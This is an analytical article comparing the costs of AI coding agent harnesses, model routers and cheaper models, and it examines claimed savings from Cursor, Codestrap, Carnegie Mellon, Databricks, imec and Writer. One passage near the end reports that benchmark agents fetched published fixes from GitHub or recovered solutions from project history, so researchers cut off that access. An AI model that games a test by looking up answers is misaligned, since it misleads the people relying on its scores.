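Cline runs inside code editors, including Cursor, and connects to models with the customer's own API keys. It has separate modes for planning a change and carrying it out, and its developer says many users plan with an expensive model and execute with a cheaper one. Faye (2026) reported in *AI coding harness openness drives Cline's open-weight growth* that token use in Cline grew 20-fold in four months as customers took up open-weight models.

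Pi is the smallest of the four. Its developer, Zechner, preferred Claude Code until it grew into "a spaceship" with mostly features he didn't use, he writes in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025). He also disliked that Claude Code's instructions changed with every release, which altered how the model behaved. Pi switches on only four tools by default: read, write, edit and run a command. Its instructions and tool descriptions total less than 1,000 tokens, according to Real Python's *Pi*.

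### What the tool costs and how many tokens it uses

The earlier example of 40 tasks a month cost $146 through Cursor and $94 through Claude Enterprise. Each bill included $74 for tokens at list price. With an open-source harness connected to Anthropic's API, the user would pay only that $74 for the same work on the same model, which is 49% less than with Cursor and 21% less than with Claude Code. Heavier users would save a smaller share by leaving Claude Code, because the $20 seat makes up less of their bill. At Jellyfish's mean of $248 in tokens, the saving would be about 7%.

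A harness that sends less text also saves money. Cutting 10,000 tokens from the instructions and tool descriptions would take 18 cents off the 50-step job on Claude Sonnet 4, or about 10% of its input cost. Systima's *Claude Code sends 33k tokens before reading the prompt; OpenCode sends 7k* suggests that the gap between real harnesses can be wider.

Some waste has little to do with the choice of harness. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike (2026) describes a startup whose agents were costing $10,000 a week. The startup found that they were reading the full log of every test run when they needed only the word "success". By fixing this and making other changes, it cut its spending sharply within a couple of days and kept most of its speed.

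### The arithmetic of routing

Suppose a company spends $100 on an expensive model, and a router moves $70 of that work to a model at a tenth of the price. The moved work now costs $7, the other $30 of spending doesn't change, and the bill falls by 63% to $37.

Some of the moved work will fail. If the expensive model has to redo 15% of it, the company pays another $10.50, which raises the bill to $47.50 and reduces the saving to 52.5%.

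More generally, if *s* is the share of spending that moves, *r* is the cheap model's price as a fraction of the expensive one's, and *f* is the share of moved work that fails, the saving is:

*s*(1 − *r* − *f*)

With a cheap model at a tenth of the price, that gives:

| Share of spending moved | Nothing fails | 15% fails | 30% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 22.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 45% | 37.5% | 30% |
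| 70% | 63% | 52.5% | 42% |

Companies that sell routers mostly claim savings near the top of this table. According to a list in The Pragmatic Engineer, Factory advertises 20–25% and Not Diamond around 30%. Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) gives 30% as the upper end of what companies report. Savings of that size would fit a router that moves about a third of spending, so 70% is an ambitious assumption.

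The price ratio can mislead too. Composer, Cursor's model, costs $0.50 per million input tokens, a twentieth of Claude Fable's price. But cached tokens on Composer cost 40% of its full input price, as Pike points out, and agents read mostly cached tokens. The input for the 50-step job would cost about 99 cents on Composer and $2.80 on Fable 5.1, a saving of 65% rather than the 95% that the list prices suggest.

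The formula also leaves out the programmer's time. If a company moves 100 average tasks, at $1.86 each, to a model at a tenth of the price and 15 of them fail, it saves about $140 on tokens. Jellyfish's figure of $12,500 a month for a junior developer works out to about $75 an hour. If the developer needs more than about seven and a half minutes to notice and sort out each failure, that time costs more than the company saved.

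### How a router judges difficulty

A router has to guess how hard a job is before a model attempts it. Pike compares this to picking easy tasks for a junior developer, where most are easy but one turns out to be horrible. With luck, a cheap model gives up quickly on that one, but otherwise it keeps going and confidently produces wrong code.

Many routers are small models trained on earlier requests. Microsoft's *Model router how it works* describes one trained on hundreds of thousands of examples to predict which model will do best on a given prompt. According to *Auto Model*, Kilo's router sorts requests by difficulty and picks the cheapest model that has done well enough on Kilo's own benchmarks.

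Cursor trains its router on what users do next. If the programmer moves on to another task, Cursor counts the answer as a success, and if she corrects the agent, it counts as a failure. The details come from O'Keefe and Volkov, in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*:

1. A predictor called Compass looks at the message, its context and the agent's recent tool calls, and estimates whether the user will be satisfied.
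2. If the request looks easy enough, the router sends it to Grok, which is cheap to run.
3. Otherwise the router classifies the request by the part of the software involved and the kind of work, such as fixing a bug in a database.
4. It then considers only models that have beaten the cheap one on that kind of work, with roughly 75% confidence that the difference is real, and chooses among them within a budget for the average request.

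Compass distinguishes easy requests from hard ones. Users were satisfied with 96% of the answers it had rated most likely to succeed, and with 71% of those it had rated least likely. But a programmer who seems satisfied and moves on may not have noticed a bug yet. Cursor also tracks how much of the agent's code stays in the project over time, which should catch some of these cases.

### Switching models can lose the cache

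Caching makes it much less attractive to route each of an agent's steps separately, even though the steps vary so much in difficulty. An uncached input token on a model with a tenth of Claude Sonnet 4's input price costs the same as a cached token on Sonnet 4, 30 cents per million.

At step 26 of the 50-step job, the conversation has reached 95,000 tokens. Sonnet would read most of it from the cache, for an input cost of 3.7 cents. The cheap model would have to read all of it as new, which would cost 2.9 cents. When Sonnet takes over again at step 27, it has to read two steps of new text instead of one, which uses up the 0.8 cents saved. If Sonnet's cache has expired by then, that call costs 29 cents instead of 4.

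Handing the whole second half of the job to the cheap model works much better. The input for the last 25 steps would cost about $1.20 on Sonnet and 14 cents on the cheap model, including reading the conversation from scratch.

So a good router rarely switches models. Kilo's router keeps the same model across related requests and switches only when a cheaper one is clearly worth it. Cursor trained its router on real conversations in which users had lost their cache when switching models, and its savings figures include the cost of those losses.

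OpenCode's founders, Jay V and Dax Raad, think ordinary routing has limited value for this reason, according to Huxiu's summary of their interviews. They prefer to have a main model split up the job and give the parts to subagents on cheaper models. A subagent has no long conversation to reread, and its work doesn't fill up the main one. If the main agent ran a code search that produced 30,000 tokens with 30 steps still to go, rereading those tokens would cost a total of 27 cents on Sonnet. Rereading a 1,000-token report from a subagent instead would cost about a cent.

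### Cursor's own router

Cursor launched a router for Teams and Enterprise customers on 22 July 2026, a week before The Next Web's article. Users choose one of three modes:

| Mode | How it picks a model | What the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cursor's older Auto rules | Auto's own price per token, whichever model answers |
| Balance | The router, with a smaller budget for frontier models | The chosen model's price |
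| Intelligence | The router, with a larger budget for frontier models | The chosen model's price |

In Balance and Intelligence, Cursor also applies its usual surcharge when the router picks another company's model.

Cursor reported that three large customers in early access paid 30–50% less than they would have if Claude Opus 4.8 had handled every request. A company whose programmers already use cheaper models for easy work would save less. But Cursor found that about 60% of its users stick to a single model, so many companies could still save money.

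The savings look smaller when measured per commit (a saved set of code changes). Cursor said Intelligence mode came close to Fable in user satisfaction at about 60% lower cost, but a commit cost $6.76 in Intelligence mode, 47% less than the $12.69 it cost on Fable 5. A commit cost $7.34 on Opus 4.8, only slightly more than in Intelligence mode, and $4.63 in Balance mode. O'Keefe and Volkov later put the savings at 68% for Intelligence against Fable and 41% for Balance against Opus 4.8, but they gave no new figures per commit.

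For companies that already used Auto, the new modes are more expensive. Cursor's documentation says that Balance and Intelligence are about twice as expensive as Cost on average. The router also can't run unless the customer allows Grok 4.5, so Cursor's savings depend partly on moving work to a model from its new owner. By default, users don't see which model answered. Cursor says people should judge the result and not the name, which is sensible, but hiding the model also makes the router harder for customers to check.

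A company can also add a third-party router to a proprietary tool. Weave's router works inside Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and sends easy requests to open-source models.

### Sapiom's 25%

Sapiom, the Anthropic-backed startup that adopted OpenCode, has forecast a 25% saving, but The Next Web reports no measured result. It also doesn't say which tool Sapiom used before or whether the company changed models at the same time.

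The figure is plausible and fairly modest. If a model cost a tenth as much and failed on 15% of the work moved to it, Sapiom would need to move a third of its spending to reach that figure. Dropping a tool's seat fee and sending shorter instructions could also produce most of the saving without any routing.

### What the change costs

Someone has to set up and maintain the harness, and small mistakes can be expensive. Many companies send all their AI requests through a proxy, a server that controls access and keeps records. Claude caches a request only if it includes special markers, and OpenCode can't always detect that a model behind a proxy is Claude. According to OpenCode's *Models*, a company that uses a proxy such as LiteLLM has to turn on the markers itself. Without them, the input for the 50-step job could cost $14.03 instead of $1.85, which would wipe out any saving described in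 this section.

The work pays off mainly at large companies. A 25% saving on Jellyfish's mean of $248 per programmer per month is $62, so a company needs about 200 programmers for the savings to cover one junior developer's salary. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloud agents are the big deal, not the Slack integration* uses Coinbase as its case study and argues that AI bills are now high enough for companies to assign engineers to cutting them.

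Security teams will want to check the default settings. OpenCode's standard agent can use its tools and reach files outside the project without asking, though it asks before reading sensitive environment files, which often hold passwords. Its commands run with the programmer's full access to files and the network. Administrators can write rules to restrict this. Pi has no permission prompts, according to KDnuggets' *Working with Pi Coding Agents*.

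Open code makes the review easier in one respect, because the team can read every line. Cline's *Open Source AI Coding, Uncompromised* says that customers' code never passes through Cline's servers. The code still goes to whichever company runs the model, and a router may send it to several. Kilo warns customers not to put confidential data through its free tier, because some providers there log prompts and use them to improve their services.

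Support and administration often cost money even when the harness is free. Kilo charges $15 per user per month for its Teams plan, and keeps single sign-on, audit logs and guaranteed service levels for a more expensive Enterprise plan. OpenCode also charges large companies per seat, at a negotiated price. A company that needs these features may save little or nothing on per-seat fees.

Smaller companies that switch to OpenCode also lose their subscription discount on Claude, because Anthropic blocked OpenCode from using Claude subscriptions in January 2026. OpenAI, however, agreed to let customers use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode, according to Huxiu, so a small team that is happy with GPT models can switch and keep its discount.

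## Where does the 97% saving come from?

The 97% figure almost certainly comes from a pilot study that the consultancy Codestrap ran with one customer, the education company Brainly, early in 2026. Codestrap used its proprietary platform, so the study didn't test an open-source harness. The study measured the cost of individual features of one kind, not a company's whole AI bill.

The Next Web opened its July article with the claim that open-source harnesses were cutting AI coding bills by as much as 97%, but later attributed the figure to a platform that Codestrap had built itself. The article didn't mention Brainly, but the percentage and the use of small models from Google and OpenAI both match the Brainly pilot. Codestrap also repeated the Brainly result in June, when it launched a managed service called the Value Factory, according to TechIntelPro's *Codestrap Unveils AI Value Factory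 for Durable Software Outcomes* (2026).

Codestrap's platform is also a harness, but Codestrap built knowledge of Brainly's code into it, which a company that installs OpenCode doesn't get.

### What Codestrap tested at Brainly

In March 2026 CodeStrap, as the company then spelled its name, announced the results in a press release. Brainly's engineers needed code for a data access layer, the part of a program that the other parts use to read and save data. In an online shop, this layer would contain functions that fetch an order, save a customer's address or search for parcels by postcode.

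These functions tend to resemble each other, but each must follow the company's own rules exactly. Brainly's rules are strict about data types and depend on an internal platform called Brainly Gene, which a general-purpose model is unlikely to know. Codestrap describes the tasks as highly complex, but they also suit a guided tool unusually well because an expert can write down the rules once and reuse them for every new function.

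Codestrap's agent, Larry, follows a fixed sequence. It clarifies what the engineer wants, writes a specification, and only then writes the code. Codestrap built the knowledge of senior engineers into this sequence. Larry ran on two small models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, while Cursor ran in its standard way on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

| | Codestrap | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per feature | about $0.06 | about $2.48 |
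| Success at the first attempt | 85–90% | 50–80% |
| Turns needed | 1–2 | 3–7 |
| Engineers needed | junior to mid-level | senior |

Cursor's cost of $2.48 was about 41 times Codestrap's. Codestrap doesn't seem to have chosen an inflated figure, since the average task in the April 2026 academic study would have cost $2.90 through Cursor.

Codestrap also claims to have beaten Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, but its announcement includes no separate results for Kiro. Those results would have been useful because Kiro can also write a specification before it writes code. If Larry beat Kiro by a wide margin, the built-in knowledge of Brainly's code would be a likelier explanation than writing a specification first.

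### How many features, and who judged them?

Codestrap's announcement leaves out how many features the engineers built, how many engineers took part and who decided whether a feature had succeeded. It refers readers to a full case study for more.

The number of features isn't given, but this matters little for the cost comparison. Costs usually vary about twofold between runs, which is very unlikely to produce a 41-fold difference in averages.

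The uncertainty in the success rates depends on how many features each tool attempted. If each attempted 20, and Larry succeeded on 17 and Cursor on 13, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26 points either way. With 200 features each, at the same success rates, the margin would be about 8 points. Cursor's best published result, 80%, was also close to Larry's worst, 85%. Codestrap doesn't explain whether the ranges cover different models, engineers or kinds of feature.

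Someone also had to judge when code was ready for production. The judges may have been engineers who knew which tool had written it, or Codestrap staff, who had a product to sell.

Adevinta's *A Pragmatic Evaluation of Software Engineering AI Tooling* is a more open report of a small pilot. In May and June 2025, 77 Adevinta engineers tried Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot on 165 real tasks over four weeks. Adevinta published confidence intervals and warned that it had assigned tools to teams to minimise disruption, not at random, and that a month was too short to measure long-term effects.

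### The cheaper models explain much of the saving

The two sides of the Brainly comparison differed in their models, their workflow and how much information they had about Brainly's code. If junior engineers used Larry and senior ones used Cursor, that could also have affected the cost. One published comparison isn't enough to separate these causes, but the models' prices give a rough idea of how much each could contribute to the saving.

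Opus 4.5 charged $25 per million output tokens and Gemini 3 Flash charged $3, according to Tunguz (2025), so Opus cost 8.3 times as much. Suppose that Cursor used only Opus, that Larry used only Gemini 3 Flash, and that the same ratio held for every type of token. The two combinations that Codestrap didn't report would then have cost roughly this much per feature:

| | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
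|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $2.48 (reported) | $0.30 (estimate) |
| Codestrap | $0.50 (estimate) | $0.06 (reported) |

Changing only the model would have saved 88%, and changing only the harness would have saved 80%. With both changes, the cheaper model leaves 12% of the original cost and the new harness leaves a fifth of that, or 2.4%. If Cursor had used Sonnet 4.5, at $15 per million output tokens, the model change would have saved 80% and the harness change 88%. The real runs mixed models, so the split is approximate, but price alone probably accounts for a large part of the 97%.

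Codestrap's pilot doesn't support the claim its chief executive, Connor Deeks, made to The Information that the value "has nothing to do with the model". He could fairly argue that the small models would have failed too often without Larry's guidance, in which case the harness made these cheaper models usable. Running Cursor on Gemini 3 Flash would test this, but Codestrap's announcement includes no such result.

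Benchmarks give some reason to think Cursor would have managed. Tunguz combined 20 of them into a rough score for how close each model came to the best result, and Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, scored 90.8, against 88.2 for Opus 4.5. But those benchmarks can't show whether Gemini 3 Flash would have followed Brainly's private rules without help.

### What the guided workflow could add

A separate experiment in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) helps explain the other part of the saving. It kept the model fixed and changed only the task description. An agent running Kimi K3 made 2,700 attempts in total at five SWE-bench Verified tasks, with descriptions ranging from the raw output of a failing test to an eight-part specification.

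Giving the agent only a user story, a short account of what the user needs and why, cost 29.7% more than giving it the full specification. Replacing user stories with full specifications would therefore save about 23% on average, and on one task the user story more than doubled the cost. Most individual parts of the specification made little difference. The most useful part was a set of examples of what the software should do in specific situations, and without it the agent needed 7% more turns.

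A 23% saving is far less than the 80% estimated for Codestrap's workflow. But when Smékal gave the agent a solution and it only had to apply it, the cost was 81% to 95% lower than with a full specification. The 80% estimate is close to the low end of that range. Larry may have nearly given the model the answer, because the rules for one data access function largely determine what the next one should look like. This is an inference, because the models and tasks were different.

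Smékal found that the description had no measurable effect on how often the agent succeeded. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement, so this result doesn't contradict Codestrap's higher success rate.

### The six cents leave out the cost of building Larry

Before Larry can write a feature for six cents, someone has to interview the experts, write down their rules and test the workflow. The cost per feature appears to cover only model use. At the $75 an hour used earlier for a junior developer, a week of setup work costs $3,000. Each feature saves $2.42 in model costs, so it would take about 1,240 features to earn that back. The experts who know the rules are likely to cost more per hour. Codestrap also charges for its service, and someone has to update the workflow when Brainly's platform changes.

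Few companies need that many similar functions in one layer of one program, so the model savings alone would rarely justify the work, but the savings in engineers' time might. At the same hourly rate, $2.42 pays for about two minutes of an engineer's time. Based on the midpoints of the published ranges, Larry needed three or four fewer turns per feature, which would easily take an engineer more than two minutes. If junior engineers can also do work that used to need senior ones, as Codestrap claims, that could be worth even more.

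Extra working time can also cancel out the saving. If an engineer spends two minutes longer answering Larry's clarifying questions than writing a normal prompt, and saves no time later, the company is no better off. Codestrap's announcement gives no measurements of working time, which would be more useful to a buyer than the 97% figure.

### How much of the whole bill could it save?

The saving applies only to work that the guided workflow can do. If such work makes up a fifth of a company's spending on coding agents, the whole bill falls by a fifth of 97%, or about 19%:

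| Share of spending on suitable work | Fall in the whole bill |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 5% |
| 20% | about 19% |
| 50% | about 49% |
| 100% | 97% |

When suitable work is a small share of a company's spending, it hardly matters whether the workflow saves 90% or 97% on that work. If the share is a fifth, the total bill falls by 18% or 19%, and even free models would save only 20%. It is therefore more useful for a company to find out how much it spends on suitable work than to settle the exact percentage. At a 97% saving, that work would have to make up about 26% of spending to match the 25% that Sapiom expects to save by changing its own harness.

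Suitable tasks may also make up a smaller share of a company's spending than of its workload. Suppose a fifth of its tasks are like Brainly's and cost $2.48 each, while the rest are harder and cost $5 each. The suitable tasks then account for 11% of spending, and a 97% saving on them cuts the total bill by about 10.7%.

Codestrap itself claims smaller savings on larger projects. When it launched the Value Factory, TechIntelPro reported, it promised to cut the cost of companies' digital transformation projects by 50–80%. That figure probably includes labour, so it can't be compared directly with a saving on model use. Codestrap also claimed to make an AI budget go more than ten times as far, which would mean a saving of more than 90% per unit of work. It gave no evidence for either claim in the announcement.

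### The June comparison: 11 cents against $1.857

In June, Codestrap published a second comparison, this time against the academic study by Bai and colleagues. Codestrap reported that one customer project used 61,000 tokens at an estimated cost of $0.11, compared with the study's average of 4.17 million tokens and $1.857. Codestrap concluded that it was 68 times more efficient at about a seventeenth of the cost.

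The two numbers measure different jobs. Codestrap produced a description of a business's concepts, a database table design, boundaries between the parts of a system, and some working logic. The study's agents fixed individual bugs in existing public software, although Codestrap described the study's average as the cost of an end-to-end workflow at a large company.

In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about 30% of its steps on such issues searching and reading code to locate the cause, and another 17% testing and checking the result. A tool that generates a new design from a brief can skip most of the searching. The study's average also includes many failed runs, while Codestrap chose a single project and reported no failures.

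The token count suggests a much shorter process. An agent with the starting context and additions assumed in the earlier 50-step example would pass 61,000 tokens on its third call. Codestrap's project may have used shorter prompts and more calls, but it can't have involved a loop of reading and testing nearly as long as the one the study measured. The company's platform also uses code generators and other conventional programs, which don't consume tokens.

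Codestrap paid about $1.80 per million tokens, four times the price of about $0.45 for the study's agents. Short jobs reread less cached text, which is cheaper, so Codestrap's higher price per token doesn't indicate waste. But it does mean that the company's 68-fold figure exaggerates the difference in cost.

Ordinary agents can now do the study's kind of task for about what Codestrap paid. In Smékal's experiment, which used a simple open-source harness and no proprietary workflow, runs averaged $0.117 at the lowest thinking setting and $0.561 at the highest. These are geometric means over only five tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable with $1.857. Still, they suggest that a newer model and a low thinking setting can close most of the gap that Codestrap credits to its architecture.

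### Why repeated work can be cheap

Codestrap's argument is stronger than its numbers. It says that a general-purpose agent works out how to do each job from scratch, even if it did a nearly identical one the day before. Codestrap instead fixes the order of the steps, the choice of model and the checks in advance, so that the model handles only what is new.

The academic study offers some support. Bai and colleagues found that about half of the less efficient models' file views and edits were repeats on the same file. A workflow that told the agent which files mattered could plausibly avoid some of these repeats.

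Haldar makes the same case independently of Codestrap. If a company keeps using a frontier model to plan a recurring job and pass data between its steps, the cost never stabilises. A specialised harness can do those parts in ordinary code and use the model only for the small fraction of the work that needs intelligence. Haldar doesn't expect the big model makers to lead this change, because they earn money by selling tokens. Codestrap has the opposite incentive, since it earns money by building specialised harnesses.

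The argument works best where the rules are stable, the job comes up often and a test can catch mistakes. Data access code at Brainly may well meet all three. Tracking down an unfamiliar fault usually doesn't, because nobody knows in advance which steps it will take.

A company with a suitable job can test whether this works without buying a proprietary platform. It could add its rules and a few good examples to the instructions of the harness it already has, run 20 or 30 features on a small model, and have engineers review the code without knowing which model wrote it. If the results are good enough, the company keeps the saving from the cheaper model, which in the Brainly comparison would have been roughly 80–88%.

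## Do other tests find that a better harness or a smaller model saves money?

Both have saved money in other tests, with the largest savings coming from smaller models. A small model can do some routine work as well as a large one for a few percent of the cost, but usually only after someone adapts the harness to the task. On coding tasks, changing only the harness has saved between almost nothing and about three-quarters of the cost, usually with little effect on quality.

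### Small models in an adapted harness

The test most like Codestrap's at Brainly comes from Carnegie Mellon University. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, with three small open-weight models on seven business tasks. Only two involved programming: writing tests for a website and refactoring (reorganising existing code). The other five were jobs such as auditing attendance records and approving budget requests.

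All the models started in the same general-purpose harness, where they had tools and did their own planning. Gemini got 89.7% of the cases right on average. Google's Gemma 4 26B, the best of the small models, got 31.4% and scored 5% or less on three of the seven tasks.

The researchers then had an AI agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrite the harness for each small model and each task. The search repeats three steps:

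1. It picks one of the harnesses tried so far and runs the small model in it on some practice cases.
2. The agent reads the full logs, works out why the model failed and edits the harness. It can change the instructions and tools, shorten long conversations differently, or add checks that run whenever the model uses a tool.
3. The small model tries the same cases in the new harness. If it does better, the search tests the harness on a second set of cases and keeps it if it beats the earlier ones.

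On the budget task, the search took 23 rounds. The final harness had a fixed procedure, fewer tools, and a check that stopped the model from sending duplicate messages to the same person. The results below come from cases that the search had not used. The first three columns of figures give accuracy.

| Task | Gemini, general harness | Gemma, general harness | Gemma, adapted harness | Cost saving against Gemini |
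|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance auditing | 96.5% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 97% |
| Budget approval | 97.3% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 92% |
| Stock alerts | 86.7% | 5.0% | 58.9% | 98% |
| Anomaly detection | 98.9% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 98% |
| Website tests | 85.7% | 9.9% | 98.1% | 97% |
| Website management | 76.7% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 92% |
| Code refactoring | 86.1% | 32.2% | 65.0% | 87% |
| Average | 89.7% | 31.4% | 80.2% | 96% |

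The paper's main claim, that small models can match large ones at 90% lower cost, holds for Gemma on four of the seven tasks. On website tests, Gemma saved 97%, the same as Codestrap's figure, and got better results than Gemini. Refactoring is closer to what most programmers use agents for, but Gemma failed 35% of the refactoring cases. If a company could spot every failure and rerun it on Gemini, it would save about 52% by the earlier routing formula, rather than 87%.

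### What the search costs and where it fails

Each search had a budget of $20, which Yang and colleagues say a company would recover after 13 runs on average. But they searched three times for each combination of task and model and kept the best harness, so finding it cost up to $60. At Gemma's average saving of $1.66 per run, recovering $60 takes 36 runs. For budget approval, which saves only about 20 cents per run, it would take about 300.

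The search also needs practice cases with answers that a program can check, about 40 for most of these tasks. If an engineer earning $75 an hour spent 15 minutes preparing each one, 40 cases would cost $750, far more than the search itself.

Adaptation did little for the weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, which averaged 25.0% even in its adapted harnesses and solved none of the stock-alert or anomaly-detection cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that a harness can take over planning and supply background knowledge, but can't replace basic abilities such as understanding a web page's code.

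Accuracy in the adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0% when the researchers added more kinds of workflow to the attendance and budget tasks. A harness adapted to one small model may not work as well with another, because models make different mistakes. Ministral had trouble with the file-editing tools, for example, while Qwen3-Coder sometimes wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. A company would therefore have to repeat the search whenever it changed models.

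Databricks, a data and AI software company, reports a smaller advantage for its own specialised product. On 401 data tasks, its Genie Code agent got 76.6% right at $0.55 per task, while the best of three general coding agents got 72.1% right at $1.09. Databricks compared whole products, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the harness.

### The same model in different coding harnesses

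Databricks has also run one of the more realistic tests of coding agents. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues asked agents to reproduce changes that the company's engineers had already written. They removed the solution from each task description and withheld the tests, which they then used to grade the agents' code. According to Vaughan's *Databricks' Internal Coding Benchmark* (2026), the study was published on 8 July, three weeks before The Next Web's article.

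The engineers ran the same models at the same thinking effort in Pi, the minimal open-source harness, and in Claude Code or Codex. Quality stayed the same, but the cost per task differed more than twofold in some cases. Pi sent about a third as much context per turn and finished in fewer runs.

Changing the model saved money too. The open-weight GLM 5.2 cost $1.28 per task, 34% less than Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.94, and the difference in quality was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 5 cost more per task than Opus ($2.09) and completed fewer tasks (81% against 87%). Opus cost about 1.7 times as much per token, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens.

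The article doesn't give the number of tasks or the average saving from Pi, so "in some cases" could mean most of the models or just one. Databricks also has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software for switching between models and harnesses.

The Belgian research centre imec got a less favourable result for Pi. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, it ran 64 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a public benchmark, in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. It used two open-weight models on rented chips and measured cost as the rent for the time all 64 tasks took.

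| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Cost of all 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Codex | 31 | about $9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 33 | $10.26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 28 | $10.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 | $22.80 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 | $45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Pi | 32 | $45 |

With GLM, Codex cost about half as much as the other two harnesses. Each solved task cost $0.69 in Codex and $1.41 in Claude Code. With Qwen, the choice of harness hardly mattered. imec's summary lists a cost of $0.35 to $0.70 per solved task, but those figures match GLM's cost per attempted task.

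imec's own results suggest that the model mattered more than the harness. Moving from GLM to Qwen cut the cost per solved task by more than half in Codex and by almost four-fifths in Claude Code. Some of that may be unused capacity, because imec rented four chips for GLM and only one for Qwen.

Pi's figures also make it look better than it should, because imec left out some runs. In those runs, one or two of Pi's agents got stuck repeating the same text until imec's software stopped them after four hours. imec assumed a fix was coming, but a company would have had to pay for those runs.

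### Longer instructions, similar results

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how much the results change when the same agent tries again, which neither Databricks nor imec reports. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. A difference of two or three solved tasks between harnesses, such as most of those in imec's test, is therefore probably due to chance.

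The effect on cost depended on the model:

- With Claude Opus 5.5, a task cost $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the others. Moving to OpenCode would save 7%.
- With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. It solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could easily be chance.
- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was the most expensive of the three on the hard tasks, about a third dearer than Claude Code.

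A company that keeps using Claude Opus therefore has little to gain from a new harness, at least on tasks like these, but one that runs GLM in Claude Code could save a lot by switching to another harness.

Claude Code opens every request with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a shorter opening doesn't guarantee a lower bill. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three.

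Much of what Claude Code adds seems to make little difference to a strong model's results. When Liu and Han removed either its file-editing tools or its command-line access, or went back to a year-old release, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in score. Park and colleagues found, on 100 coding tasks, that harness design significantly affected cost but had minimal effect on accuracy.

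*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a larger gap, with the number of tokens per solved task varying by a factor of 40 depending on the harness. The paper infers that spending would also vary by a factor of about 40, all else being equal, but caching would probably narrow the gap.

Harnesses can still affect quality. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other two harnesses, apparently because it stops when the model's reply reaches the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompts the model to continue. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 percentage points on the hard tasks. The best harness for a company's old model may therefore not suit its new one.

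Scores in all these tests also depend on whether agents can look up the answers. In 71% of Liu and Han's early DeepSeek and Qwen attempts with web access, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut off the internet. Databricks found that its agents could recover the solution from the project's history, so it blocked access to that history. A company that builds its own test needs similar safeguards, or it may pick a cheap model that scored well by looking up the answers.

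### Writer's 40% and the missing 15%

The figures cited most often in arguments about harnesses come from Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses. According to the newsletter ByteBuilders, Writer found that improving the harness saved 40%, while changing the model saved 15%.

The October version of Writer's paper supports the first number but not the second. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 22 tasks, first in a conventional harness and then in Writer's own. The average cost per task fell by 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12, and the quality score went from 0.78 to 0.81, which the paper treats as no change. In the conventional harness, switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest saved 36%.

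A cheaper model could save even more than 36%, because Writer chose models with similar costs, ranging only from $0.16 to $0.25 per task in the old harness. In the Carnegie Mellon test, Gemini cost 40 times as much as Gemma when both ran in the same harness. In Writer's new harness, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $0.15 per task to Gemini Flash 3.5 at $0.07 would save 53%, more than the average saving from the new harness.

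Changing both the harness and the model can save more than changing the harness alone. Writer's model, Palmyra X6, cost $0.25 per task in the old harness and $0.12 in the new one. Moving from Palmyra in the old harness to Gemini Flash in the new one would save 72%, but the average quality score would be somewhat lower.

Writer's test has little to do with programming. The tasks included answering questions about documents, making slides and generating images, and AI models judged the results. The cost calculation also uses the full price for all input, with no discount for cached text. That could overstate the saving if Writer's harness mainly removed text that would have been discounted, or understate it if the new harness caches better than the old one.

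Smaller models did not always benefit. Qwen 3.6 became 44% cheaper, but its average quality score fell slightly, and its score on tasks that used outside tools fell from 0.65 to 0.50. On tasks that required delegating work to subagents, which the new harness allows, Qwen scored 0.42 and Claude Sonnet scored 0.85. Ali and colleagues recommend switching off delegation for weaker models and giving them fewer tools, much as the search at Carnegie Mellon did for Gemma.

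The authors work for Writer, and they compared its new product with a single run of an older setup. The Next Web's *Writer bets on cheaper AI agents with Palmyra X6* sensibly advises treating such figures with caution. The saving is believable, since all six models became at least a third cheaper, but it reflects the waste in one company's old harness. Customers of Claude Code or Cursor may have much less waste to remove.

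### The 41–80% saving from caching

Another widely quoted range comes from *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The researchers compared three ways of caching against no caching in more than 500 sessions in which agents searched the web to answer research questions. To switch caching off, they put a new random code at the start of every prompt, so that no two prompts began alike.

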